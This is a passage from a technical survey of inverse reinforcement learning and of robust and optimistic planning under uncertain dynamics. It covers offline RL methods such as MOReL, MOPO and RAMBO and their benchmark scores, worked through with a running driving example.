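People can also hold wrong beliefs because they simplify the task. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) models demonstrators who plan with a simplified version of the task. A driver whose mental map leaves out the shortcut acts as if q were zero, even if other drivers often use the shortcut.

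An observer who knows a bound on the driver's error can test rewards against the beliefs the driver might hold instead of against possible dynamics. If q is 0.3 and the driver's belief is within 0.2 of it, the belief lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The observer can then certify rewards with c of at least 0.5 and exclude those with c below 0.1. This leaves the true reward undecided instead of wrongly excluded. More recordings of the same choice will not narrow this range.

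The alternative is to infer the beliefs too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) posed this problem with three unknowns: the reward, the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics. Behaviour alone cannot separate the reward from the beliefs. If the expert randomises as above, the frequency of a1 reveals only c minus the believed q. A driver with c = 0.41 who believes q is 0.3 behaves exactly like one with c = 0.21 who believes it is 0.1.

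Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude by counting unknowns that, in general, many combinations of reward and transition model produce the same policy. With 10 states and 2 actions, for example, a policy has 10 free probabilities, one per state, while a reward has 20 entries and a transition model has 180 free probabilities. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem in general.

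Wei and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the expert's beliefs are accurate. They tested three values of λ in a 5 × 5 grid world where an agent cannot move diagonally. With λ = 0.001, the inferred beliefs included many diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and the inferred reward was high far from the goal. With λ = 0.5 or 10, the beliefs included fewer diagonal moves and the reward was high only near the goal. This is a good result if the expert knows the grid, but for the driver who wrongly believes that q is 0.1, a large λ would move the inferred belief to 0.3 and the inferred c from 0.21 to 0.41.

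Tasks with a known reward provide better evidence about beliefs. Suppose a researcher pays drivers 1 for reaching the shortcut and a fixed amount for taking the ring road. If drivers care only about money in this task, the ring-road payment at which a driver switches routes equals the driver's believed q. The researcher can then use that belief to interpret the driver's ordinary trips. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is known because servers want to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of a server's beliefs, researchers can infer from where the player serves how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

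Economists more often fix the beliefs and infer the reward, assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and that the reward for one action in each state is known. If the expert randomises in a known way, the behaviour then determines the rewards for the other actions. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions for a changed environment.

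### Why copying is enough in the original environment

Call a reward r and a transition model p′ a compatible pair if p′ is in the consistent set and the expert is optimal under r and p′. The observer does not know which pair is the true one. In the original environment this does not matter, because by definition

$$J(\pi^E; r, p') = J^*(r; p') \quad \text{for every compatible pair}$$

Copying the expert is therefore optimal whichever pair is true. An agent that infers a reward and plans with it can at best do equally well, and it can do worse if it combines the reward from one pair with the model from another. For example, c = 0.4 and q = 0.6 are each possible when a2 is untried, but an agent that plans with both will leave the ring road, which the expert never did.

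The argument requires an optimal expert. If a driver has c = 0.2 and believes that q is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, copying the driver loses 0.1. An agent that knew the driver's reward and the real dynamics would take the side street. To correct the driver in this way, an agent needs evidence that separates the driver's beliefs from the driver's goals.

Copying an expert from a few recordings can also be hard. In CLARE's tests with only expert data on Walker2d, plain imitation scored 1,666 and CLARE scored 4,991. A learnt reward and a simulation can help an agent return to familiar states after a mistake. But these scores measure performance in the original environment, so they are evidence that reward learning is a good way to copy the expert, without being evidence that the learnt reward is the expert's.

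Some rewards encode only the expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that, if the expert randomises, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. With the usual bonus for randomising, every state then has an optimal value of zero under any transition model, because the action probabilities sum to one. An agent trained on this reward therefore copies the expert in every environment.

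A reward is therefore worth inferring mainly to use it in new environments, to predict what people will do there, and to check a proposed reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred Danish car owners' preferences under high taxes on new cars, then predicted the effects of a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax. Denmark's car tax had varied too little for the researchers to predict these effects from past behaviour alone. In another study, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

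### Bounding the loss in a new environment

Even an expert who randomises in a known way leaves a function of the state undetermined, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes, and this can change the predictions for a new environment. If q is 0.3, we can replace the reward of 1 in s2 with an immediate reward of 0.3 for a2. The action a2 is still worth 0.3, so behaviour in s0 does not change. If q rises to 0.6, a2 is worth 0.6 under the original reward but still 0.3 under the altered one. With c = 0.4, an optimal driver then leaves the ring road only under the original reward.

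To bound the loss from using a policy π in a new environment, the observer has to consider every compatible pair. Let g(p′) be the new transition model if the old one was p′. The largest possible loss is

$$\max_{p' \in \mathcal C}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal R(p')}\ \big[\,J^*(r; g(p')) - J(\pi; r, g(p'))\,\big]$$

Replacing ℛ(p′) with the whole super-feasible set still gives a valid upper bound. However, the observer can then choose the reward and the model separately, so the bound includes combinations that the expert's behaviour has ruled out.

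Suppose a2 is untried, so c and q can each be anything from 0 to 1. The expert's choice of a1 shows that c is at least q. Roadworks then raise q by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Over the pairs of c and q compatible with the expert's choice, an agent that stays on the ring road loses at most 0.1. If the observer chooses c and q separately, c can be 0 while q is 1, and the bound is 1. This separate bound would be 1 even without the roadworks, when copying the expert loses nothing.

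Compatible pairs also give a general guarantee for copying after a small change. Because the expert's return is optimal under the old model, the loss in the new environment equals

$$\big[J^*(r;g(p')) - J^*(r;p')\big] + \big[J(\pi^E;r,p') - J(\pi^E;r,g(p'))\big]$$

Each bracket compares returns before and after the change. If no action's probabilities change by more than e in L1 distance, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, each bracket is at most eH(H − 1)/2. The total loss is therefore at most eH(H − 1). With H = 10 and e = 0.01, that is 0.9, where returns range from −10 to 10. If the observer chose the reward and the model separately, the expert might already have been far from optimal before the change, and no such bound would hold.

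The exact maximum over pairs is hard to compute because the compatibility condition multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. The observer can easily generate example pairs by choosing a model, V and A, then calculating the reward from the formula. But the largest loss among these examples is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so it does not guarantee safety.

The link between reward and model makes no difference if the observer knows the new environment completely. Suppose q is 0.6 there and c can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent loses up to 0.6 by taking a1 and up to 0.4 by taking a2. If it takes a1 with probability 0.4 and a2 otherwise, it loses at most 0.24. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* instead uses a centroid, or average, of the candidate rewards. If every c from 0 to 1 counts equally, the average is 0.5,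 and an agent that plans with it always takes a2. This maximises the average return over the candidates, but the agent loses 0.4 if c is 1.

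## Planning for the worst or the best case when the reward is known

An engineer who has chosen a reward still has to choose a policy, often without knowing the transition model any better than before. The best-case and worst-case models can also help with this choice.

### The robust problem and the optimistic problem

Let 𝒞 be the consistent set again. A pessimistic planner looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return, and an optimistic planner for the one with the highest possible return:

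$$\text{robust: } \max_{\pi}\,\min_{p'\in\mathcal C} J(\pi;r,p'), \qquad \text{optimistic: } \max_{\pi}\,\max_{p'\in\mathcal C} J(\pi;r,p')$$

In the two-stage example with c = 0.4, the side street a2 has reached s2 in 30 of 100 trials, so the L1 ball allows any q from 0.06 to 0.54. The pessimist plays a1 because it returns 0.4 in every consistent model, while a2 guarantees only 0.06. The optimist plays a2 because it might return 0.54.

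A planner who trusted the observed frequency of 0.3 would also play a1 at c = 0.4, so caution makes no difference there. Caution changes the decision when c is between 0.06 and 0.3, and optimism changes it when c is between 0.3 and 0.54.

Dean and colleagues state that an agent following the best policy for the worst-case model earns at least that model's value in the true environment, provided the true model is in the set. The best-case model's value is an upper bound on what any policy can earn, and does not guarantee how much the chosen policy will earn.

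With a confidence set, the guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the true model, a result Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. It can hold more often because the policy may still achieve the guaranteed return when the set misses the true model.

### When a fixed deterministic policy is enough

For L1 balls and probability intervals, the planner can choose the action with the highest worst-case Q-value in each state. No policy has a better guarantee, even if it randomises or remembers the whole trip. Grand-Clément traces this model to work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem later studied a looser version, in which the probabilities in different states are independent but those of different actions in the same state may be tied. The robust Bellman equation for that version, with discount factor γ, is

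$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here 𝒫(s) contains the allowed combinations of probabilities for all the actions in state s. If each action's probabilities can vary independently of the others', the minimum moves inside the sum and the equation becomes the earlier worst-case update with discounting. If they can't, the planner may need to randomise its choice of action.

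The two-street example, in which exactly one street is open, has a tie of this kind. A driver who makes one trip does best by tossing a coin to choose a street. Suppose instead that the driver returns to the start after every trip and the same street stays open forever. Each trip takes two steps, reaching the far end gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Tossing a coin before every trip guarantees a return of 2.37. Tossing a coin once, seeing which street is open and then always taking it guarantees 4.29. A driver who knew from the start which street was open would get 4.74.

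That advantage disappears if the set also contains every mixture of the two models. In one mixture, each street is open on half the days at random, so the driver learns nothing useful from the first trip about the next, and 2.37 is again the best guarantee. Adding the mixtures makes the set convex, and Grand-Clément proves that a planner never needs memory when the set is convex and the states are independent.

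| Consistent set (including its boundary) | What the robust planner may need |
|---|---|
| Every state and action independent | A fixed action in each state |
| States independent, actions tied, set convex | Fixed probabilities for the actions in each state |
| States independent, actions tied, set not convex | Memory of earlier transitions |
| States tied | Memory, and a policy that depends on the starting state |

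With a fixed number of stages, the action or its probability may also depend on the stage.

The best randomised robust policy can require irrational action probabilities, even in a small problem. In one example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, where the set has a simple description, the best probability of playing the first action is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. However, the planner rarely has to mix many actions. If a single unknown number determines all the transition probabilities in a state, the planner needs to mix at most two actions there.

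The robust policy is also optimal for the worst-case model, but when actions tie, a policy that is optimal for that model may not be robust. In the two-street example with mixtures, each street is open half the time in the worst-case model. Every policy is optimal in that model, even one that always takes the same street and so guarantees nothing. An engineer who computes the worst-case model and gives it to an ordinary planner could therefore get a policy with no worst-case guarantee.

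The optimistic problem avoids these complications because planning in a single model never requires memory or randomisation. For any consistent set, whatever its shape and however its members are linked, some optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state.

### When optimism is right

The optimist's choice of a2 is hard to defend if the driver makes only one trip, but a driver who makes the same trip every day also gets data from a disappointing one.

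Suppose the true q is 0.3 and the driver updates the L1 ball after each trial. The optimist keeps playing a2, losing 0.1 per trip on average, until the upper limit for q falls below 0.4. If the observed frequency stays at 0.3, this happens after about 586 more trials, or 686 in total. The optimist then switches to a1 for good, having lost about 59.

Now suppose q is 0.45. The optimist plays a2 from the start and, as long as the ball contains the true model, never stops, so the loss is zero. The pessimist stays on the ring road and loses 0.05 on every trip. Its range for q never narrows, because it never tries the side street. After 10,000 trips it has lost 500 and still has only the original 100 trials.

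Exploration algorithms are built on this asymmetry. Their guarantees concern regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Let π be the optimist's policy and p the true model. If p is in the consistent set, then

$$J^*(r;p)-J(\pi;r,p)\ \le\ \max_{p'\in\mathcal C}J^*(r;p')-J(\pi;r,p)$$

The right-hand side is what the best-case model predicts the policy will earn minus what the policy actually earns on average. With q = 0.3, the model at first predicts 0.54 and the policy earns 0.3, so the difference is 0.24, while the loss is 0.1. A policy can therefore lose a lot only if the model overestimates its earnings by a lot. That can happen only if the policy visits transitions whose probabilities are still uncertain, and those visits provide the data needed to estimate them.

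After n trials, the width of a confidence range is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Summing 1/√n over N trials gives about 2√N, so the total loss grows like √N and the average loss per trial approaches zero. The regret bound for the exploration algorithm UCRL2 has the same square-root growth.

No such argument works for the pessimist, who expects 0.4, receives 0.4 and has no reason to change anything.

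The argument for optimism requires that the agent can try again. UCRL2's bound is proportional to the environment's diameter, which is infinite if one mistake can lead to a state that the agent can never leave, so the bound is then useless. An optimistic driver who wastes a morning on a side street can take another route the next day, but may not get another chance after trying a bridge that collapses.

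### Optimism about the reward and the dynamics together

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an agent that has to learn the reward as it explores and never sees a numerical reward. After each episode, a person says whether the trajectory or a fixed reference trajectory is better. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the agent has to learn the weights.

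The agent keeps one confidence set for the weights and another for the transition model. Before each episode, it selects the reward and model that together allow the highest value, and follows the best policy for that pair. In the driving example, suppose the reward in s2 is between 0.5 and 1, and q is between 0.06 and 0.54. The side street is then worth between 0.03 and 0.54, and the agent plans as if it were worth 0.54. A trip that reaches s2 provides evidence about both unknowns, because the driver sees where the street leads and the person then judges the result.

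Unlike when an observer infers the reward from an expert's choices, selecting the reward and the model separately is valid in Ni and Lai's setting, because the person judges a finished trajectory and their preference depends only on the features of that trajectory and the reference.

Some of the person's answers may be false. Ni and Lai allow an adversary to see each honest answer and reverse up to C of them over K episodes. A reversed answer does the most damage when it concerns features that few earlier comparisons have covered, so the algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, which it sets before the answer arrives. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the algorithm consistently had lower regret with this weighting than without it.

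The agent also guards against bad luck by maximising conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories, which equals the ordinary expected return when α is 1. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about unknown probabilities but cautious about random outcomes. Suppose α = 0.5, the reward in s2 is 1 and the optimistic value of q is 0.54. The side street then yields no reward on 46 per cent of trips, so the worst half of trips average only 0.08. The agent therefore chooses the certain return of 0.4, even with the optimistic value of q.

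Ignoring logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, the regret over K episodes grows at most like

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}+\frac{H}{\alpha}\left(SA+S\sqrt{AK}\right)$$

The last term comes from having to learn the transitions and disappears if the agent knows them. The number κ is a lower limit on how steeply the chance of preferring a trajectory rises with its reward. If κ is small, people's answers give little information about how much two trajectories differ in reward. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3 and the other two by 10.

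If the number of reversed answers, C, is fixed, the average regret per episode goes to zero as the number of episodes, K, grows. If the adversary keeps reversing one answer in a hundred, C grows with K, and the bound no longer implies that the average regret goes to zero.

### The case against independent worst cases

The most common complaint about robust planning is that its worst case is implausible. A rectangular set lets every transition turn out badly at once, even when the planner has no reason to expect the errors to occur together.

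Suppose a longer side route has ten junctions. At each one, the driver receives a reward of 0.1 with an unknown probability, which may differ between junctions, and otherwise receives nothing. At every junction, the driver received the reward in 30 of 100 independent trials, and the consistent set allows each probability to be anything from 0.06 to 0.54. The ring road gives a reward of 0.2.

The pessimist sets all ten probabilities to 0.06, values the side route at 0.06 and takes the ring road. But the route's return is the average of the ten probabilities, and independent sampling errors mostly cancel in an average. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for the return is about 0.27 to 0.33, so the side route is almost certainly better than the ring road.

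Planners have several ways to respond, and in this example every one of them changes the decision.

| Method | Ring road | Side route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent worst cases | 0.20 | 0.06 | Ring road |
| At most four junctions at their worst | 0.20 | 0.204 | Side route |
| One shared probability, with pooled trials | 0.20 | 0.22 | Side route |
| Smaller radius, chosen for the total | 0.20 | 0.28 | Side route |
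| Largest possible loss (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.14 | Side route |
| Average over a posterior | 0.20 | 0.30 | Side route |

The original worst case also has a defence. Grand-Clément shows that if the environment may choose new probabilities on every visit, separately for each state and action, then any consistent set gives the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Remembering past transitions doesn't help either, because they don't predict the environment's next choice. Independent worst cases are therefore the right model for an opponent who adapts or conditions that shift unpredictably, but a poor model of a road layout that stays the same from day to day.

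#### Coupled sets

One way to link the transitions is to limit how many can go wrong. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the probabilities can differ from their estimates at most k times in a trajectory. With k junctions at 0.06 and the rest at 0.3, the side route is worth 0.3 − 0.024k, which is better than the ring road for k up to 4 and worse for k = 5. The choice of route therefore depends on k, which the trials do not determine.

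This model is still easy to solve. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, which multiplies the number of states by k + 1, and then runs a backward calculation. The method assumes the agent can tell when a departure has happened. Grand-Clément questions this assumption because an agent normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities behind it. The assumption makes no difference in the ten-junction example, because the driver has no decisions left after choosing the route.

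Another option is to assume that transitions share a few unknown components. If all ten junctions have the same probability, the driver can pool the data into 300 successes in 1,000 trials. With the settings used for the two-stage example, the L1 ball contains probabilities from about 0.22 to 0.38.

The improvement comes entirely from pooling. If the shared probability could still be as low as 0.06, the worst case would again be 0.06 at every junction. Grand-Clément proves a similar general result for discounted problems in which every transition is a known mixture of independent unknown components. When rewards depend only on the state and action, ignoring the sharing does not change the guaranteed return of any fixed policy. Sharing can change that return when rewards also depend on the next state, but then even computing a policy's worst case is NP-hard with a single component, so an efficient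 general method is unlikely to exist.

Ties between states reduce pessimism when bad conditions in one state imply good conditions in another, as when exactly one of two streets is open. But they can also make the right action depend on where the agent might have started. In Grand-Clément's example with two possible starting states, an agent that certainly starts in the second state should always play a1 there. If both starting states are equally likely, it should toss a coin in the second state, because the model that is worst for one state is good for the other.

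#### Smaller radii

A guarantee about the return does not require a set that contains the true model. For the side route, the planner only needs a common lower limit for the ten probabilities that their true average exceeds in 95 per cent of datasets. By the normal approximation, this limit is about 0.276. All ten true probabilities are above it in only about 3 per cent of datasets, but the guaranteed return of 0.276 still holds in 95 per cent.

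The smaller radius gives valid limits for this route and this reward. A planner who computes such limits for a thousand routes and picks the one with the highest lower limit will tend to choose a route whose trials were lucky, and must widen the limits to allow for that. If the set contains the whole true model, its limits hold for every policy at once.

#### Regret as the criterion

A planner can also minimise its largest possible regret, which for a single decision is the loss compared with the best choice under the same model. The driver could lose as much as 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34 by taking the ring road, but at most 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14 by taking the side route. A planner using this rule therefore chooses the side route, even though the set of models is as wide as before.

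At c = 0.4 in the two-stage example, the largest losses are 0.14 for a1 and 0.34 for a2, so a planner who must choose one action stays with a1. A planner who can randomise does better by playing a2 with probability 0.29, which limits the expected loss to about 0.10 in every model. The pessimist has no reason to randomise, since any chance of playing a2 lowers the guaranteed return.

Regret is harder to compute over several stages because both returns have to come from the same model, which also makes the exact compatibility test for rewards harder.

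#### Averaging over a posterior

A planner with a prior can maximise the average return over the posterior instead of planning for the worst or best case. With a flat prior, 30 successes in 100 trials give an average q of 0.304. The planner then takes the ten-junction route when the ring road gives a reward of 0.2, and plays a1 in the two-stage example when c is 0.4.

Averaging returns across models is different from planning with the average model. Suppose a route returns 1 only if the driver succeeds at two junctions that share one unknown success probability, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Under the average model, the probability is 0.3 and the return is 0.09, but the true average return is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. If the ring road has a return of 0.1, a driver who plans with the average model wrongly chooses the ring road. The two calculations agree if the probability is drawn independently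 at each junction.

A posterior also shows when optimism loses more than it can be expected to gain. After 30 successes in 100 trials, the chance that q is above 0.4 is only about 2 per cent. The expected gain from knowing q exactly would be about 0.0004 per trip, or 4 over 10,000 trips, so losing almost 60 to find out whether a2 is better makes no sense. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the chance is 30 per cent, and the expected gain would be about 275 over 10,000 trips. With so little data, a planner who averages over the posterior and looks far enough ahead would try the side street too.

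## Choosing a policy from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is the task of choosing a policy from existing data when the planner cannot collect more before acting. The data might be a hospital's records from last year or a robotics team's logs of an old controller. Pessimistic methods dominate this field, although most of its algorithms only approximate a worst case.

### Why one learned model is not enough

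The obvious approach, fitting a single transition model to the data and planning in it, tends to choose policies whose values the model overestimates, because planning searches for high predicted values. Suppose the ring road is worth 0.4 and each of 20 side streets is worth 0.3, but the model's estimates for the side streets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is then a 97 per cent chance that at least one side street looks better than the ring road. The best-looking side street has an estimated value of 0.49 on average, but a driver who takes it gets 0.3.

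This problem is worse in longer tasks because the backward calculation takes a maximum at every stage, so an overestimate late in the task also raises the values of earlier states. The resulting policy leads to states that the data barely cover, where the errors are largest. An agent that could keep exploring would drive down the street and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot.

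Let π̂ be the best policy in the learned model p̂, let p be the true model, and let π be any other policy. Since π̂ is at least as good as π in p̂,

$$J(\pi;p)-J(\hat\pi;p)\ \le\ \underbrace{J(\pi;p)-J(\pi;\hat p)}_{\text{error about }\pi}\ +\ \underbrace{J(\hat\pi;\hat p)-J(\hat\pi;p)}_{\text{error about }\hat\pi}$$

The model's error on π̂ is the difficult one to keep small, because the model must be accurate for every policy the search might choose. That requires data on nearly everything those policies might do.

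### The coverage guarantee

Planning for the worst case removes the error about π̂ from the bound. Let π̂ now be the policy with the highest worst-case return over the consistent set 𝒞, and suppose that 𝒞 contains the true model. For any comparison policy π,

$$\begin{aligned} J(\hat\pi;p) &\ge \min_{p'\in\mathcal C} J(\hat\pi;p') && \text{because } p \text{ is in } \mathcal C\\ &\ge \min_{p'\in\mathcal C} J(\pi;p') && \text{because } \hat\pi \text{ has the best worst case}\\ &= J(\pi;p)-\Big[J(\pi;p)-\min_{p'\in\mathcal C} J(\pi;p')\Big] \end{aligned}$$

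The pessimistic policy's true return is therefore lower than that of the comparison policy π by at most π's true return minus its worst-case return. That difference depends only on how well the data determine π's return, so π is the only policy the data need to cover well.

In the two-stage example with c = 0.4 and q between 0.06 and 0.54, always playing a1 returns 0.4 in every consistent model, so the pessimist is guaranteed at least 0.4. If the true q is 0.5, the pessimist loses at most 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 compared with playing a2, and the actual loss is 0.1. Adding a thousand streets that nobody has tried would not change either bound, but it would very probably mislead a planner that uses a single model.

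The data always cover the policy that collected them, so with enough data the pessimistic method does about as well as that policy. Doing much better requires data that also cover a much better policy. If every recorded driver took the same bad route, the guarantee is only that the chosen route will be about as good as that one.

The optimistic explorer's bound depends instead on the uncertainty about the policy it chose, which shrinks as the explorer collects data. With a fixed dataset, this uncertainty never shrinks, so a planner is better off with a bound that does not depend on it.

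Uehara and Sun, in work from 2022, summarise coverage in a coefficient C(π). It compares a model's average squared error along the path of π with its average squared error on the data, for the consistent model where this ratio is highest. If 𝒞 contains the true model, C(π) is at most the largest ratio between how often π visits a state and action and how often the data do. The lemmas that Ni and colleagues use for a finite set of candidate models then limit the pessimist's loss to

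$$\frac{4}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal C|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, for N recorded transitions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, C(π) = 10 and a logarithm of 10, it takes 1.6 billion transitions to bring this below a tenth of the largest possible return. The formula is useful for seeing which data help, but far too loose for deciding how much to collect.

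The three-line argument works with any lower bound on the true return, not only the one from a worst-case model. Suppose a planner can compute L(π) ≤ J(π; p) for every policy π. A planner who maximises L loses to π by at most J(π; p) − L(π), for the same reasons as before. The planner can therefore replace the worst case with a lower bound that is easier to compute, and the guarantee is useful if that bound is close to the true return for good policies.

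### How practical methods build a worst case

Four approaches from 2020 to 2022 shaped later work, and Ni and colleagues relate all four to robust Markov decision processes.

MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of networks and measures how much they disagree about each action. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the action leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which carries a large penalty. If the penalty is large enough, no real environment could be worse. Below the threshold, MOReL treats the learned model as correct, so it assumes the worst case only in unknown regions.

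Many methods that learn no transition model do something similar by considering only actions that occur in the data. Ni and colleagues prove that this restriction is equivalent to planning for an environment where every untried action leads to the lowest possible reward forever. That environment is a true worst case for missing data, but it doesn't account for sampling error in the existing data.

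MOPO (Yu and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent enter uncertain regions and subtracts a penalty λU(s, a) from the reward there, where U measures uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ni and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind from a softened robust problem. An adversary may choose any distribution over next states, but pays α times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the estimated one. With V for the value of the next state, the adversary can push the average down to

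$$-\alpha\,\ln \mathbb E\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb E[V]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[V]}{2\alpha}$$

Suppose the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. For α = 1, the exact expression gives 0.21 and the variance penalty gives 0.195. For α = 0.25, the exact expression gives 0.09, but the variance penalty gives −0.12, which no transition model could produce because the next state is never worth less than 0. The variance also includes randomness in the outcome, so an action that a million trials have shown to be a fair coin toss still gets the full penalty. Disagreement within an ensemble is a better measure because it shrinks as data accumulate, but the networks may all make the same mistake. MOPO's penalty is therefore a proxy for the worst case, and whether it ever overestimates a policy's value depends on λ and on how closely U follows the real errors.

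RAMBO (Rigter and colleagues, 2022) keeps training the transition model while the agent plans. It trains the model to fit the data while giving the current policy the lowest possible value. The aim is to find the worst case, but gradient training may stop at a model that isn't the worst one, and the policy's estimated value is then higher than its worst-case value.

Uehara and Sun analyse the full problem of finding the policy with the best worst-case return over all models that stay close to the data on average. Their worst case is the true minimum over these models, and the coverage guarantee applies to it. The problem is hard to solve because each candidate policy needs its own search for the worst model.

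| Approach | Treatment of poorly known actions | True worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL | They lead to a permanent bad state | Only beyond the disagreement threshold |
| MOPO | They cost a penalty | No, a stand-in |
| RAMBO | The model learns to make them look bad | In aim, but training only approximates it |
| Uehara and Sun | The worst model in a set decides | Yes, but rarely computable |

Most successors changed the measure of uncertainty. MOBILE (2023), for example, penalises disagreement about the value of the next state instead of disagreement about the state itself. This makes sense because an error in predicting the next state does no harm if the predicted and actual states have the same value.

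### Recent scores for pessimistic methods

The standard test is D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated tasks. Its most popular part contains data from three running robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, controlled by policies of different quality. "Random" data come from random actions and "medium" data from a half-trained policy, while "medium-replay" and "medium-expert" data are more varied. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

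In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that, at every update, uses the network in an ensemble that predicts the lowest value for what follows. They call this a proxy for planning over the whole set. It is only a proxy because it mixes networks from step to step and doesn't protect against an error that all the networks share.

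The algorithm also penalizes each new policy for departing from the previous one. For a fixed set of models, an update cannot lower the worst-case return. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the new policy's worst-case return minus its penalty is at least the old worst-case return. Since the penalty is never negative, the new worst-case return is also at least as high as the old one. Repeated updates converge to a robust policy.

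The algorithm averaged 89.1 across 18 datasets. The next best, an earlier pessimistic method called PMDB, averaged 88.2, while RAMBO averaged 68.0 and MOReL 65.1. The lead over PMDB comes entirely from one dataset, Walker2d medium-replay, where the algorithm scored 96.4 and PMDB scored 79.9. PMDB scored higher on five of the six HalfCheetah datasets.

A more informative experiment showed that pessimism clearly helps, at least in this algorithm. It replaced the worst network with a randomly chosen one and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, by a median of about 10 per cent and by 72 per cent on Hopper random. The variation between runs also grew on every dataset, up to 34-fold.

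Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the usual transition model with an energy-based one in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary network trained on a ball that bounces sometimes left and sometimes right may predict that the ball goes straight on, which never happens. An energy-based model gives every candidate next state a number, low for plausible states and high for implausible ones, so it can represent both bounces. Fang and colleagues train the model to distinguish real next states from false ones that closely resemble them.

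Like MOReL, the planner uses a threshold, ending an imagined trajectory when even the most plausible next state has a high energy. Elsewhere, it subtracts a penalty for disagreement about values, as MOBILE does. Fang and colleagues bound the loss by the model's error along the optimal policy's path, plus 2R/(1 − γ) times the probability that the optimal policy ever enters the cut-off region, where R is the largest reward. Coverage again matters only for the comparison policy, but gaps in that coverage can loosen the bound considerably. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a 5 per cent chance of entering the cut-off region adds 10 to the bound, when the largest possible return is 100.

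Ending a trajectory gives the agent zero reward from then on, which is pessimistic only if rewards are not negative. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, zero is the best possible future return, so the rule would encourage the agent to enter unknown regions. MOReL's explicit penalty avoids this.

The energy-based method averaged 80.8 on 12 datasets, against 80.0 for MOBILE, and was ahead on nine of them. The table compares the methods on these 12 datasets, so the averages for Lin and colleagues' algorithm, PMDB and MOReL use only the 12 matching scores out of 18.

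| Method | Treatment of uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL (2020) | Permanent bad state | 64.3 |
| RAMBO (2022) | Model trained against the policy | 67.7 |
| MOPO (2020), retuned | Reward penalty | 70.3 |
| PMDB (2022) | Pessimistic weighting of models | 79.9 |
| MOBILE (2023) | Penalty for disagreement about values | 80.0 |
| Ni and colleagues (2026) | Average over an ensemble | 80.1 |
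| Fang and colleagues (2026) | Cut-off and value penalty | 80.8 |
| Lin and colleagues (2026) | Worst ensemble member | 82.2 |
| VIPO (2025) | Penalty, with a model trained for consistent values | 83.6 |

The scores come from different papers, with different training lengths and numbers of runs, so gaps of one or two points mean little. The gap of more than ten points between the oldest and newest methods is probably real, but both groups are pessimistic, so it reflects better models and training more than pessimism. A method without any penalty also scores in the middle of the newer group, which weakens the case for pessimism.

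### Guarding against a changed environment

Some robust methods address a different problem, in which the environment changes after data collection. The engineer then chooses the size of the set based on the change they expect, and more data do not shrink it.

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. Its set contains every model within a KL divergence of δ from the estimated one. The worst-case value is the adversary's expression from above minus αδ, maximized over α. The planner therefore searches over one number instead of all distributions, and a network is trained to predict the best α for every state and action.

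The training data came from the normal environment, and the tests used altered ones. In LunarLander, a landing task, with engine power altered by 20 per cent, the robust version earned a reward of 240 and every other method earned less than 180. With 30 per cent less power, it earned 9.8 times as much as SAC, partly because SAC earned so little. On HalfCheetah, with the damping of a joint altered by up to 50 per cent, its reward stayed above 6,300 while SAC's fell below 5,950. These are good results for robustness to changes in the environment, but they are not evidence about gaps in the data, because the data covered a broad range of actions.

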